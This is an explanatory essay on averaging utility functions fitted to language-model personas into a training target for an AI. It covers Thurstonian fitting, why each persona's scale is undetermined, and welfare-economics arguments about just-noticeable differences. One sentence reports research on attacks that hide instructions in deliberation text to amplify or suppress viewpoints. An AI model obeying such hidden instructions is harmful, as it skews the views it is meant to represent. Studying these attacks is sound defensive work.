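# Normalizing simulated personas' utility scales before averaging them into an AI target

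## Simulated personas and the averaged utility target

One way to choose an AI system's values is to average the preferences of simulated people. A developer prompts a language model to answer in the role of many different people, then fits a utility function to each simulated person's choices. This function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The developer normalizes the functions by setting the scale of each person's numbers, then averages them and trains an AI towards the result. The choice of scale can change which outcome has the highest average.

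Here, a persona is a language model prompted to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a 58-year-old divorced nurse in Ohio. The personas whose utilities are averaged form a panel. They all compare items from one outcome list, a fixed set of described states of the world. The idea goes back to *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models and then retrained a model to match the votes of a simulated citizen assembly.

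### Asking for preferences in pairs

Their measurements use pairwise elicitation. The model reads two short descriptions, labelled A and B, and the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It may reply only with a letter. The descriptions vary enormously in importance and include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty rates, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

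A language model draws its replies from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same comparison. This variation is called choice noise. To measure it, Mazeika and colleagues gave the model each comparison 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, and recorded the share of answers that went to each outcome.

Asking each question in both orders matters because some models favour a letter. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first, though it always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering A as the model's way of expressing indifference when it can't choose a tie. Counting both orders records such a case as a 50–50 split, and across a wide range of models this gave utilities that predicted other choices markedly better.

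The prompt gives no baseline for judging the two descriptions. A model that already assumes a cure for cancer may assign little value to news of one, so Mazeika and colleagues warn that utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. Their warning is about models, but the same problem would arise with two personas that have different background beliefs.

Asking about every pair in a list of 500 outcomes would take 124,750 comparisons, so the researchers used 8,965 pairs. They first fitted utilities to randomly chosen pairs, then added more pairs in batches and refitted after each batch. The added pairs were mainly ones whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far.

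### From answers to utilities

The fit uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the value of an outcome o as a random quantity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which has a mean μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o). Each time a comparison comes up, the model imagines one draw for each of the two outcomes, and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, their difference is also Gaussian, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that this difference is positive:

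P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. The mean μ(o) is the Thurstonian utility of the outcome.

Suppose x has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.6, while y has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.8. The gap between the means is 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model predicts that x is chosen roughly 16 times in 20. If both standard deviations were half as large, the same gap would give Φ(1.6), which is about 0.95, or 19 times in 20.

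In practice, the shares are known, and a computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities come close to them. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to estimate. The researchers then check the result on pairs left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities identified the preferred option in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for an artificial respondent that chose letters at random. A good fit therefore indicates an orderly set of preferences, though the 92.0% figure is for GPT-4o answering without a persona.

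The same procedure works on personas. Mazeika and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with lines such as "You are Joe Biden" and obtained utilities for more than 30 political figures and party averages over a list of 150 American policy proposals. They mapped these utilities alongside those of language models to see which politicians the models resembled. Among the simulated politicians whose utilities they correlated, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.98, and Sanders and Donald Trump the least, with 0.13. So one model can produce clearly different utilities under different names, at least for famous people whose views are common in its training data. A census profile gives the model much less information about a person's views.

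### The simulated citizen assembly

The politicians served only for comparison. For a training target, Mazeika and colleagues chose the citizen assembly, a body of randomly selected people who deliberate on a contested public question and look for consensus. They objected to leaving a model's values alone because the measured utilities showed political bias and unequal values for human lives. They considered an assembly a reasonable source of replacement values.

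The citizen profiles came from the 2023 American Community Survey, a household survey by the US Census Bureau, and gave age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. The researchers assigned each profile a party, Democrat or Republican, at random with equal probability, so there were no independents. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the citizens. The researchers instructed it to answer from the biases and beliefs that fit the profile, and not to assume far-left views for a Democrat or moderate views for a Republican. The two party instructions are lopsided because they pull Democrats towards the centre and push Republicans away from it, and this presumably affected the votes.

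The outcome list had 373 entries, and the researchers selected 12,746 of the 69,378 possible pairs as questions. For each question, they drew six citizen profiles, and each simulated citizen cast one vote without discussion. The target was the fraction who chose the first outcome, so it could take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth.

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training it further on 10,196 of the questions. The training penalized the model when its probabilities departed from the vote fractions. After a 4–2 vote, for example, the penalty was lowest if the model gave the first option a probability of two thirds. A second penalty kept the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to their original values, to protect its general abilities.

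On the remaining 2,550 questions, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The gain is large, but the test was narrow. Only the questions were split between training and testing, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test mostly involved familiar outcomes in new pairings. Majority agreement also treats a 4–2 vote the same as a 6–0 vote. The share of open-ended questions in which the model named its own highest-utility option, however, fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%. Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because language models stood in for the human participants.

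This assembly produced vote shares. The experiment drew profiles separately for each question, so a citizen who voted on one pair did not vote on the next unless the same profile happened to be drawn again. One vote on one pair is almost no evidence of how a persona would rank 373 outcomes, and the experiment did not fit a utility function to any individual persona. One could fit a Thurstonian model to the pooled votes, but it would describe the assembly as a single chooser.

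Pooling also hides whether a split vote comes from uncertainty or disagreement. A 4–2 vote for x is recorded as a target of two thirds in either case. Six citizens who are all unsure, each choosing x with probability two thirds, will produce that vote fairly often. Four citizens who always choose x and two who always choose y will produce it every time.

Later work has focused on whether simulated people represent real ones at all. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, moves from census profiles to digital twins, which are models personalized to particular citizens. Using data from an online experiment in Brazil, he examines whether a twin can predict its citizen's preferences on policy proposals the citizen has not yet evaluated. The simulated answers can therefore be checked against a real person's, which was not possible with the assembly. The thesis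 also studies attacks that hide instructions in the text of a deliberation to amplify some viewpoints or suppress others.

Other researchers are more sceptical. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses survey data from South Korea's public deliberation on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors, with profiles that include each participant's answer in the first wave of the survey. It concludes that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in policy decisions. The title of *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) describes a related problem. If models do compress the differences between people, a panel of personas will be more alike than the population it represents, and adjusting the utility scales afterwards cannot restore the missing variety.

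### The mean-utility target

The mean-utility target is a variant of the assembly that keeps each persona in place for the whole outcome list. Every persona on the panel answers enough comparisons to support its own Thurstonian fit. If the panel has n personas and μᵢ(o) is the fitted utility of outcome o for persona i, the target value of the outcome is the plain average:

M(o) = (μ₁(o) + μ₂(o) + … + μₙ(o)) / n

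To train a model on these values, a developer could convert differences in M into choice probabilities and use those in place of the assembly's vote fractions. The developer would have to assume a noise level for the averaged chooser, since M contains only the means.

Estimating each persona's utilities separately would take much more data. By default, Mazeika and colleagues compare 2N·log₂N pairs for N outcomes and collect 20 answers per pair. For 373 outcomes, that is about 6,370 pairs and 127,000 answers per persona, more than the 76,476 answers the whole assembly gave in the original experiment (six votes on each of 12,746 questions). A panel of 100 personas would need nearly 13 million answers. Repeating each question fewer times would reduce these numbers but make the utilities less certain.

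One reason to average the personas' utilities rather than take majority votes is that averaging always gives the AI a consistent ranking to learn. Majority votes can run in a circle, with x beating y, y beating z and z beating x, even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. Welfare economics also has a tradition of adding up utilities, and John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in 1955.

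The main attraction of averaging utilities is that the mean reflects intensity, or how strongly each persona prefers one outcome to another. A single vote shows only which outcome a persona prefers. The share of many votes also reflects intensity a little, because a persona with a weak preference will sometimes vote the other way. But once a persona chooses y practically every time, a stronger preference for y can't raise the share any further, while it can still change the mean. The table below shows an invented panel of three personas, with the noise term (the square root in the formula) equal to 1 throughout.

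| | Utility of x minus utility of y | Probability of choosing x |
|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Persona 2 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Persona 3 | −3.0 | 0.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 56% |

An AI trained on the expected vote share would learn to favour x, which gets 56% of the votes, while one trained on the mean would learn to favour y, because the third persona's strong preference outweighs two mild ones. Someone who thinks that a severe loss to one person can matter more than small gains to two others will see this as the reason to use the mean.

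But the average in the last row treats the third persona's 3.0 and the others' 1.0 as if they were in the same unit. The fit doesn't determine the zero point or scale of each persona's utilities. Halving the third persona's utilities and its noise would turn the 3.0 into 1.5 without changing any of its predicted answers, and the average gap would then be +0.17, in favour of x. We can't say which outcome the panel prefers on average until we choose a common unit for the personas' utilities.

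## What a fitted utility scale leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to all of a persona's utilities leaves its predicted answers unchanged. So does multiplying its utilities and noise by the same positive number, such as one half.

### Shifting and stretching one persona's utilities

Take any number b and any positive number a. Replace every μ(o) with a·μ(o) + b, and every σ(o) with a·σ(o). The constant b cancels when we subtract one mean from another, so the gap between x and y becomes a·(μ(x) − μ(y)). The noise term becomes √(a²σ²(x) + a²σ²(y)), which equals a·√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)). The probability of choosing x depends only on the gap divided by the noise term:

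a·(μ(x) − μ(y)) / (a·√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))) = (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))

The factor a also cancels, so both sets of numbers give the same choice probability for every pair of outcomes. Collecting more answers therefore can't distinguish them.

Shifting or stretching the scale preserves the ratios between gaps. If x lies three times as far above y as y lies above z, it still does afterward. The information about these ratios comes from the persona's inconsistent choices. As Mazeika and colleagues note, consistent preferences by themselves fix a utility function only up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any renumbering that keeps the order. If a persona always made the same choice between the same options, utilities of 1, 2 and 3 would fit no better than 1, 2 and 100. A persona wavers more between options whose utilities are close, and the assumption of bell-shaped noise converts the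 frequency of wavering into a distance.

Some uses of fitted utilities need no common scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether a model does better work when success would bring about an outcome it prefers. It takes the preferred outcomes from the top third of each model's ranking and the less preferred ones from the bottom third. Shifting or stretching a model's utilities does not change that ranking. An average across personas is more sensitive to scale, because stretching one persona's utilities gives that persona more weight.

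### What this does to the average

Suppose the developer adds a different constant bᵢ to each persona's utilities. If every persona has rated every outcome, the average M(o) changes by (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)/n for every outcome, so the gaps between the averages and their ranking stay the same.

The constant added to each persona's utilities matters when personas rate different parts of the list, which a developer might have them do because one full fit takes about 127,000 answers. Suppose only persona 1 rates x, along with two outcomes that are each 1.5 lower. Only persona 2 rates y, along with one outcome it likes equally and one that is 2 lower. If the developer sets each persona's worst outcome to 0, x gets 1.5 and y gets 2, so y is ahead. If the developer instead sets each persona's average to 0, x gets 1.0 and y gets 0.67, so x is ahead.

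Measuring all utilities from one shared outcome would make the zero point less arbitrary. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks language models for the highest price they would accept for an item. It sets the utility of buying nothing to 0, because adding a constant to every outcome's utility would not change the model's choices. A panel could likewise set the utility of "nothing changes" to 0, provided every persona compared it with at least one other outcome. But a different reference outcome could still produce a different ranking.

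The unit matters even when every persona rates everything. Let dᵢ be persona i's utility for x minus its utility for y, and let aᵢ be its scale factor, the positive number that multiplies its utilities before averaging. The gap between the two averages is then

M(x) − M(y) = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ) / n

The scale factors work as voting weights. If all the personas prefer one outcome to another, it has the higher average whatever the factors are, but if even one disagrees, their answers don't determine which average is higher, because a large enough factor lets a single persona outweigh all the rest. Personas that rate only part of the list have this problem as well as the problem with zero points.

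Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor does not change the ranking, which depends only on the ratios between the personas' units. For a panel of 100, there are 99 independent ratios to set. A common factor can still affect training. If the developer doubles every utility but keeps the noise of the averaged chooser at 1, a target probability of 84% becomes 98%.

### Using noise to fix the unit

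The usual way to choose a unit is to fix the amount of noise. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) uses a single standard deviation σ for the noise in utility differences and sets it to 1, because the model determines utilities only up to scale. A gap of 1 then means that the persona chooses the higher-utility outcome 84% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98%.

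Other conventions give different numbers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits utilities for 500 items to language models' answers, sets σ to 1 for each item. The noise in the difference between two items then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's, uses a logistic curve instead of a bell curve, and the gap between two items' utilities is the natural logarithm of the odds that one is chosen over the other.

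| Convention | Choices for a gap of 1 | Choices for a gap of 2 | Gap that means 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of a difference set to 1 | 84% | 98% | 1.00 |
| Noise of each outcome set to 1 | 76% | 92% | 1.41 |
| Bradley–Terry | 73% | 88% | 1.67 |

A developer can avoid these discrepancies by using one convention for the whole panel. But personas may also differ in how noisy they are, and setting everyone's noise to 1 turns those differences into differences in utility.

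Suppose two personas both value x above y by 2 units. One has noise of 1 and chooses x 98% of the time, while the other has noise of 2 and chooses x 84% of the time. If the fit sets both noise levels to 1, the fitted gaps are 2 and 1. The same happens for every pair, so the noisier persona gets utilities half as large, and half the weight in the average, although its values are the same. A third persona with noise of 1 that cares half as much about everything would give the same pattern of answers as the noisier one, so pairwise choices alone can't distinguish the two.

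Economists encountered this problem, which they call the scale problem, when fitting similar models to people's choices, such as how to travel to work. A 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere is a standard reference. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which cites Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice for the bell-curve model, gives each type of person a separate noise level in its equations, but this doesn't determine what those levels are. Economists can estimate how much noisier one group is than another if they assume that both have the same tastes, since a uniform difference in fitted utilities must then come from noise. That assumption can't be used for a panel meant to represent different values.

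Mazeika and colleagues let σ differ between outcomes, so their model can show that a persona is less sure about one outcome than about another. This doesn't solve the problem either. The persona's overall level of noise remains undetermined because, by the proof above, every σ can grow together.

Fitted scales can differ a great deal in practice. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* fitted Bradley–Terry scores to language models' responses to 43,960 questions that each pitted two values against each other. "Dramatic craft" scored 1.73 higher than "narrative restraint" for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 higher for xAI's Grok-4. In an average taken without normalization, one Grok-4 would outweigh four models that had GPT-4.1-mini's gap in the opposite direction.

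Tim thinks the results suggest that Grok-4 has the strongest value preferences of the models tested. The scores also predicted Grok-4's behaviour on new questions unusually well, with 88.1% accuracy compared with 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. But less noise would produce both the large gaps between scores and the high accuracy, so the data don't show that Grok-4's preferences are stronger. Personas played by a single model might also differ less than these separate models do.

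### Settings that change the spread

Even if a developer accepted noise as a fair common unit, the amount of noise would depend partly on how the developer runs the model and fits the data.

The fitted utility gap between two options depends on the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a score, divides the scores by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. When the options appear in one fixed order, the log-odds of answering A rather than B are the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature, so halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A 73% preference becomes 88%, and the Thurstonian gap goes from 0.62 to 1.18. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, which leaves no noise to serve as the scale's unit.

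If the model also favours a letter, a lower temperature can shrink the fitted utility gap instead. Suppose the log-odds of choosing x would be 1 without this bias, and a bias towards A adds 2 when x is option A and subtracts 2 when x is option B. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses x 95% of the time when it is option A and 27% when it is option B, which averages to 61%. At 0.5, the rates are 99.8% and 12%, which average to 56%. The fitted utility gap falls from 0.28 to 0.15. So the same change in temperature could stretch one persona's utilities and shrink another's if one favours a letter more strongly than the other.

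Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in most of their experiments. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) adopts the same temperature for its study of 144 education scenarios. This makes the two studies easier to compare, but 1.0 is only a default setting.

**Number of repeats.** If a persona chooses x every time, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite. One common remedy adds half an answer to each side, so ten out of ten counts as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, which gives a gap of 1.69. Twenty out of twenty gives 1.98, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 2.58, even though the persona is equally consistent in all three cases. The number of repeats therefore limits the gap a single pair can show, and this reduces the gaps of the most decisive personas most.

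Indirect comparisons can raise the ceiling on measurable utility gaps. If a persona chooses x over m 84% of the time, and m over y 84% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between x and y is 2, without any unanimous answers. Mazeika and colleagues mostly add pairs with similar utilities, which helps build these chains. But a chain can't measure the gap to an outcome that loses every comparison every time, as an asteroid impact might, so how far that outcome lies below the rest depends on the fitting method.

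A developer can avoid sampling by reading the model's probabilities for the two letters directly, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does. If the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 1, a probability of 99.99% for one letter implies a utility gap of 3.72. That is nearly twice the gap that twenty identical answers would give.

In preliminary experiments, Mazeika and colleagues found that collecting more than 20 answers per pair barely changed the utilities. They also found that GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers than to temperature. Neither result is about personas, whose decisiveness could vary more.

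The Stanford course slides *Choice Model P1* recommend fitting choice models by maximum likelihood, optionally with regularization. Maximum likelihood finds the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Regularization penalizes large utilities, which keeps them finite when a persona's answers are unanimous.

The strength of the penalty affects the spread of the fitted utilities. Suppose a persona chooses x over y ten times out of ten. If the penalty subtracts d²/2 from the log-likelihood, where d is the gap between the two utilities, the fitted gap is 1.47. A penalty four times as strong gives 0.86. With the weaker penalty, a hundred unanimous answers would give 2.38, because more data can outweigh the penalty. A persona that answers fewer questions therefore tends to get smaller utilities, and so less weight in the average.

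If a persona always answers A, counting both orders gives a gap of zero, which is correct if the persona is indifferent. But a milder habit of answering A can make a firm preference look weak. Suppose a persona answers A automatically half the time and otherwise always chooses x. Averaged over both orders, it chooses x 75% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.67. Without the habit, all twenty answers would have been x, and the gap would have been 1.98.

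A persona's habit of choosing a particular answer letter could halve all of its utility gaps without lowering the accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues measured, because their measure only checks which outcome is preferred. Their predictions improved when they counted both orders of the options, but this doesn't rule out that the gaps have shrunk this way.

### Why correlations can't check the scale

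Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's utilities stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into other languages, varied the punctuation and wording, relabeled the answer options A and B, and placed the questions inside long software engineering logs. They measured stability mostly with Pearson correlations, which exceeded 0.99 across different temperatures.

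A Pearson correlation is unaffected by shift and scale, because it subtracts the mean from each set of utilities and divides by the standard deviation before comparing them. If every utility at one temperature were twice its value at another, the correlation would still be 1. The results are therefore good evidence that the relative spacing of outcomes is stable, but they don't show whether the scale is stable.

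The same limitation applies to the correlations between simulated politicians, such as 0.98 for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 for Sanders and Trump. The table below shows how closely an average of two politicians' utilities would match each politician's own. It uses the reported correlations, but the spreads are invented.

| Pair | Spread | Match with Sanders | Match with the other politician |
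|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Equal | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Hers twice his | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sanders and Trump | Equal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sanders and Trump | Trump's twice Sanders's | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The scale hardly matters when two politicians agree on nearly everything. But with Sanders and Trump, doubling the spread of one politician's utilities turns an even compromise into something close to that politician's own views.

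A better test would compare the personas' spreads with each other. If one persona's standard deviation is 1.5 times another's at a temperature of 1, a developer could check whether the ratio is still 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5, or with more repeats. Both spreads may change, as long as their ratio stays the same. This test only works if the fitting code hasn't already given every persona the same spread.

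It is unclear whether Mazeika and colleagues rescale their fitted utilities. Their paper doesn't mention rescaling when it explains the Thurstonian model. It says that they "aligned" the mean utilities from different runs before correlating them, but not how. It also compares the results with artificial utilities between −3 and 3, chosen to match the scale of the real ones. 500 normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 would span roughly that range, which is consistent with rescaling but doesn't prove it.

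The answer affects how to read two of their results that don't rely on correlations. The first is that the utilities of more capable models differ less from each other, as measured by the standard deviation between models for each outcome, which depends on each model's unit. The second is that the utilities of seven outcomes barely changed across ten points in a software engineering log. This could be evidence of a stable scale, but if the code gives every fit a standard deviation of 1, the overall spread could not have changed.

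*Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, an independent tutorial based on Mazeika and colleagues' method, does rescale the utilities. Its code subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and adjusts the noise to match. As the proof shows, this doesn't change any predicted choice. But a decisive persona and a hesitant one with the same relative spacing now get identical utilities and differ only in their noise. Averaging these utilities amounts to variance normalization, even if the developer didn't choose it. Anyone who builds a panel with Mazeika and colleagues' released code should therefore check for a rescaling step first.

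## Averaging without normalizing, with choice noise as the unit

A developer who averages fitted utilities without normalizing them has still chosen a scale. If the fit sets every persona's noise to 1, consistent personas get more weight in the average than hesitant ones with the same values.

### Equal values, unequal noise

Suppose we know, in a common unit, how much two personas value the outcomes x, y and z. Persona 1 prefers x to y as strongly as persona 2 prefers y to x, and both value the compromise z fairly highly. Persona 1's choice noise is 1 and persona 2's is 3, so the fit divides persona 2's values by 3.

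| | True value, persona 1 | True value, persona 2 | Average | Fitted utility, persona 1 | Fitted utility, persona 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| y | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The compromise has the highest average true value, but x has the highest average fitted value. Persona 1's favourite has a higher average fitted value than the compromise whenever persona 2 is more than twice as noisy as persona 1.

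We can't tell from the personas' answers that this is a mistake, because persona 2 might instead care less about everything, in which case x should win. Anyone who averages without normalizing therefore needs a reason to use choice noise as the unit of utility.

### The just-noticeable difference

The best available reason for this approach comes from a tradition in economics that takes its unit from the psychology of perception. A just-noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect with a set probability, usually 75%. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, used jnds to measure sensations. The economist Francis Edgeworth applied the method to pleasure in his 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus*. His principle was that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." By this principle,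 a person ten increments above zero has as much pleasure as two people at five increments each have together.

Counting jnds and averaging raw utilities rank outcomes the same way if a persona's noise is the same for every pair. In the bell-curve model, a persona chooses the better outcome 75% of the time when the gap is 0.67 noise units, so dividing a fitted gap by 0.67 converts it to jnds. The divisor is the same for every persona, so the ranking of the averages doesn't change. In the table above, x and y are 4.4 jnds apart for persona 1 and 1.5 jnds apart for persona 2.

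A defence of this unit needs four premises:

1. The frequencies of a person's choices show how large one of their utility gaps is relative to another.
2. The noise in those choices reflects a limit on the differences that the person can notice.
3. A just-noticeable gain for one person is worth as much as a just-noticeable gain for any other.
4. The value of an outcome to the group is the sum of these gains and losses.

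Gérard Debreu gave conditions for the first premise in 1958. Suppose that whenever someone chooses a over b at least as often as c over d, they also choose a over c at least as often as b over d. If the options also vary finely enough, there is a utility function whose larger gaps go with higher choice frequencies. The only other functions that fit are shifted or stretched versions of it. The result therefore lets us compare two gaps for one person, but it does not set the unit of each person's scale.

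His condition can fail in fits that let noise vary between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues' fit does. A persona can then choose more consistently between two outcomes with a small utility gap that it judges steadily than between two with a large gap that it judges erratically. Such a persona has no single jnd, and its weight in a raw average depends on how the fitting code sets the overall noise level.

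Edgeworth gave no argument in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) for the claim that everyone's jnds are equally valuable. He called it "a first principle incapable of proof" and compared it to the rule in probability theory that treats cases we can't tell apart as equally likely. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed a similar rule in 1952, in which each person can distinguish a limited number of levels of satisfaction and a move of one level counts the same for everyone.

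Later economists tried to derive the principle from something more basic. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024) restates an argument first published in 1975. Its main axiom is that society should choose x over y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody has a noticeable preference for y. Ng then imagines making half the population better off and the other half worse off, each person by just less than they can notice. A slightly larger gain for the first half would make society better off, and a slightly larger loss for the second half would make it worse off, so at the boundary social welfare stays the same.

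He then makes a second change of the same kind with different halves. The first person gains again and the last person loses, while everyone else returns to where they started. The first person is now up two units, the last is down two, and social welfare is unchanged. Since the same argument applies to any two people, a unit must have the same value whoever gains it, and social welfare must be the unweighted sum of everyone's units.

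### Objections to the axioms

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, accept Ng's conclusion but dislike his axiom. Suppose one person wouldn't notice losing a cent, but someone else would notice gaining it. Ng's axiom supports the transfer. Argenziano and Gilboa think this feels like deception, because losses that nobody notices now may become noticeable in the long run.

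They start from an observation by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1, yet most people care how much sugar is in their coffee. Luce therefore described preferences with a utility function u and a threshold δ. A person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) > δ.

Argenziano and Gilboa give society a threshold too. Under their Consistency axiom, society prefers a change that affects only one person exactly when that person does, so a gain to one person reaches society's threshold at the same point as it reaches their own. One jnd therefore adds the same amount to social welfare whoever gains it and however well off the others are, so jnds can be summed across people, though the sum is exact only for changes of whole jnds. In the theorem, each person's weight is 1/δ, which makes the weights inversely proportional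 to the jnds, although Argenziano and Gilboa call them proportional in their abstract.

This theorem gives limited support to averaging personas. Consistency covers cases in which one person's bundle of goods changes and everyone else's stays the same. It doesn't cover the outcomes that personas compare, such as a fall in global poverty, because these are the same for the whole panel. The mean-utility target also has no threshold, since it ranks one outcome above another even if their averages differ by only 0.001, and Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that Consistency rules out a society without a threshold. Anyone averaging the personas would therefore have to assume directly that society doesn't care whose utility rises by one jnd, which is the premise the theorem was supposed to support.

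Ng's axiom does apply to outcomes that affect everyone. For example, suppose the threshold is 75%, half the panel chooses x over y 76% of the time, and the other half chooses y over x 74% of the time. The axiom then ranks x higher. So does the raw average, since the first half favors x by 0.71 noise units and the second half favors y by 0.64. But a developer who relies on this axiom also has to accept the one-cent transfer.

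### Whether finer discrimination means a greater stake

Some everyday cases support the idea that jnds track what is at stake. Argenziano and Gilboa mention reserved parking for disabled drivers. A disabled person is likely to notice every extra 100 metres and every step, while a healthy person may not notice them at all. Similarly, a starving person notices what 10 cents of bread adds, but someone who consumes $500 of goods a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar. Counting jnds therefore favours progressive taxation without a separate assumption that money matters more to the poor.

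Their own counterexample has one excellent bottle of wine and one ordinary one. A connoisseur perceives many jnds between them and a layperson perceives none, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa think this seems unfair because the layperson could have learned to appreciate good wine, and may have lacked only the money to practise. They reply with a model in which drinking good wine in one period makes a person more sensitive in the next. Maximizing total jnds can then mean giving the layperson some of the good wine now, so that two people can enjoy it later.

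This reply applies only to people who can learn. If drinking good wine never made the layperson more sensitive, the model would keep favouring the connoisseur. The reply also has no clear equivalent for a panel, because personas don't develop their tastes between questions.

Edgeworth accepted the unequal result and concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure, which he thought generally rose with evolution, should receive more resources. William Thompson, an earlier writer on the distribution of wealth, had objected that such differences came from education. Edgeworth replied that knowledge of heredity had made this view untenable. Argenziano and Gilboa's answer to the wine example is closer to Thompson's view than to Edgeworth's. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) treats evolution as central to Edgeworth's project of making utilitarianism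 an exact science grounded in psychophysics and evolutionary biology.

A harder problem for panels is that a persona can choose consistently without caring much. One persona might always choose the kayak over the bicycle but barely care which it gets. Another might hesitate over a policy that would change its life because it sees good arguments on both sides. If the second persona hesitates about everything, raw averaging gives it little weight. A dogmatic persona therefore gets more weight than a thoughtful one, even if their preferences are equally strong.

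A defender could reply that people choose more carefully when more is at stake, so their choices are less noisy. This is plausible for one person facing several decisions. But the unit problem concerns differences between people, and one person may be more careful than another about everything.

Very large stakes are also hard to measure in practice. To show that intensities make sense, Ng compares a bite from a non-poisonous ant with being thrown into boiling water. Avoiding the boiling water is far more important, perhaps thousands of times more. But someone would choose to avoid either one almost every time, so measuring the ratio would require a chain of intermediate outcomes. Even if avoiding the ant bite were a gap of only 1, a gap of 1,000 would take 500 steps of size 2, each with the better outcome winning 98% of the time. The list that the simulated citizens voted on had only 373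 outcomes.

### When the noise comes from a sampler

The second premise is a claim about minds, that noise reflects a limit on what the person can notice. For example, a person who confuses two cups of coffee can't taste the difference. But when a persona gives different answers to the same question, the immediate cause is a random draw from the model's probabilities, and the developer sets the sampling temperature.

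Whether the defence works depends on why one persona's probabilities are closer to 50% than another's. The temperature alone doesn't defeat it. If all personas run at the same temperature and have no bias towards a letter, raising the temperature shrinks all their log-odds by the same factor, so their relative weights stay about the same. Randomness in the mechanism doesn't defeat the defence by itself either, since human choices presumably also depend on random events in the brain.

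With a short profile, the likely reason is that the model lacks information about what the person thinks. Suppose 70% of nurses with a given profile prefer x to y by 3 noise units and the other 30% prefer y by 3. Each nurse would choose the same way almost every time. A model given only the profile might choose x 70% of the time, and the fit would give this persona a gap of 0.52, while the average gap among the real nurses is 1.2. If a longer profile stated that this nurse supports x, the persona would choose x almost every time and could get a gap of 3. Its weight on this question would be nearly six times as large, even though the nurse's values would be the same.

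Counting jnds therefore gives more weight to personas that the model can predict confidently. These may be famous people, people with long profiles, or people whose opinions follow their party's, but none of that gives them a greater stake in the outcome.

The weights also depend on which model simulates the personas. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models express preferences with greater average confidence and more consistently across different wordings of a comparison. They tested models answering without a persona, but if the result also holds for personas, a panel that mixes models would give more weight to the personas simulated by the more capable ones. Even if one model simulates every persona, upgrading it could change the relative weights, since decisiveness might increase more for some personas than for others.

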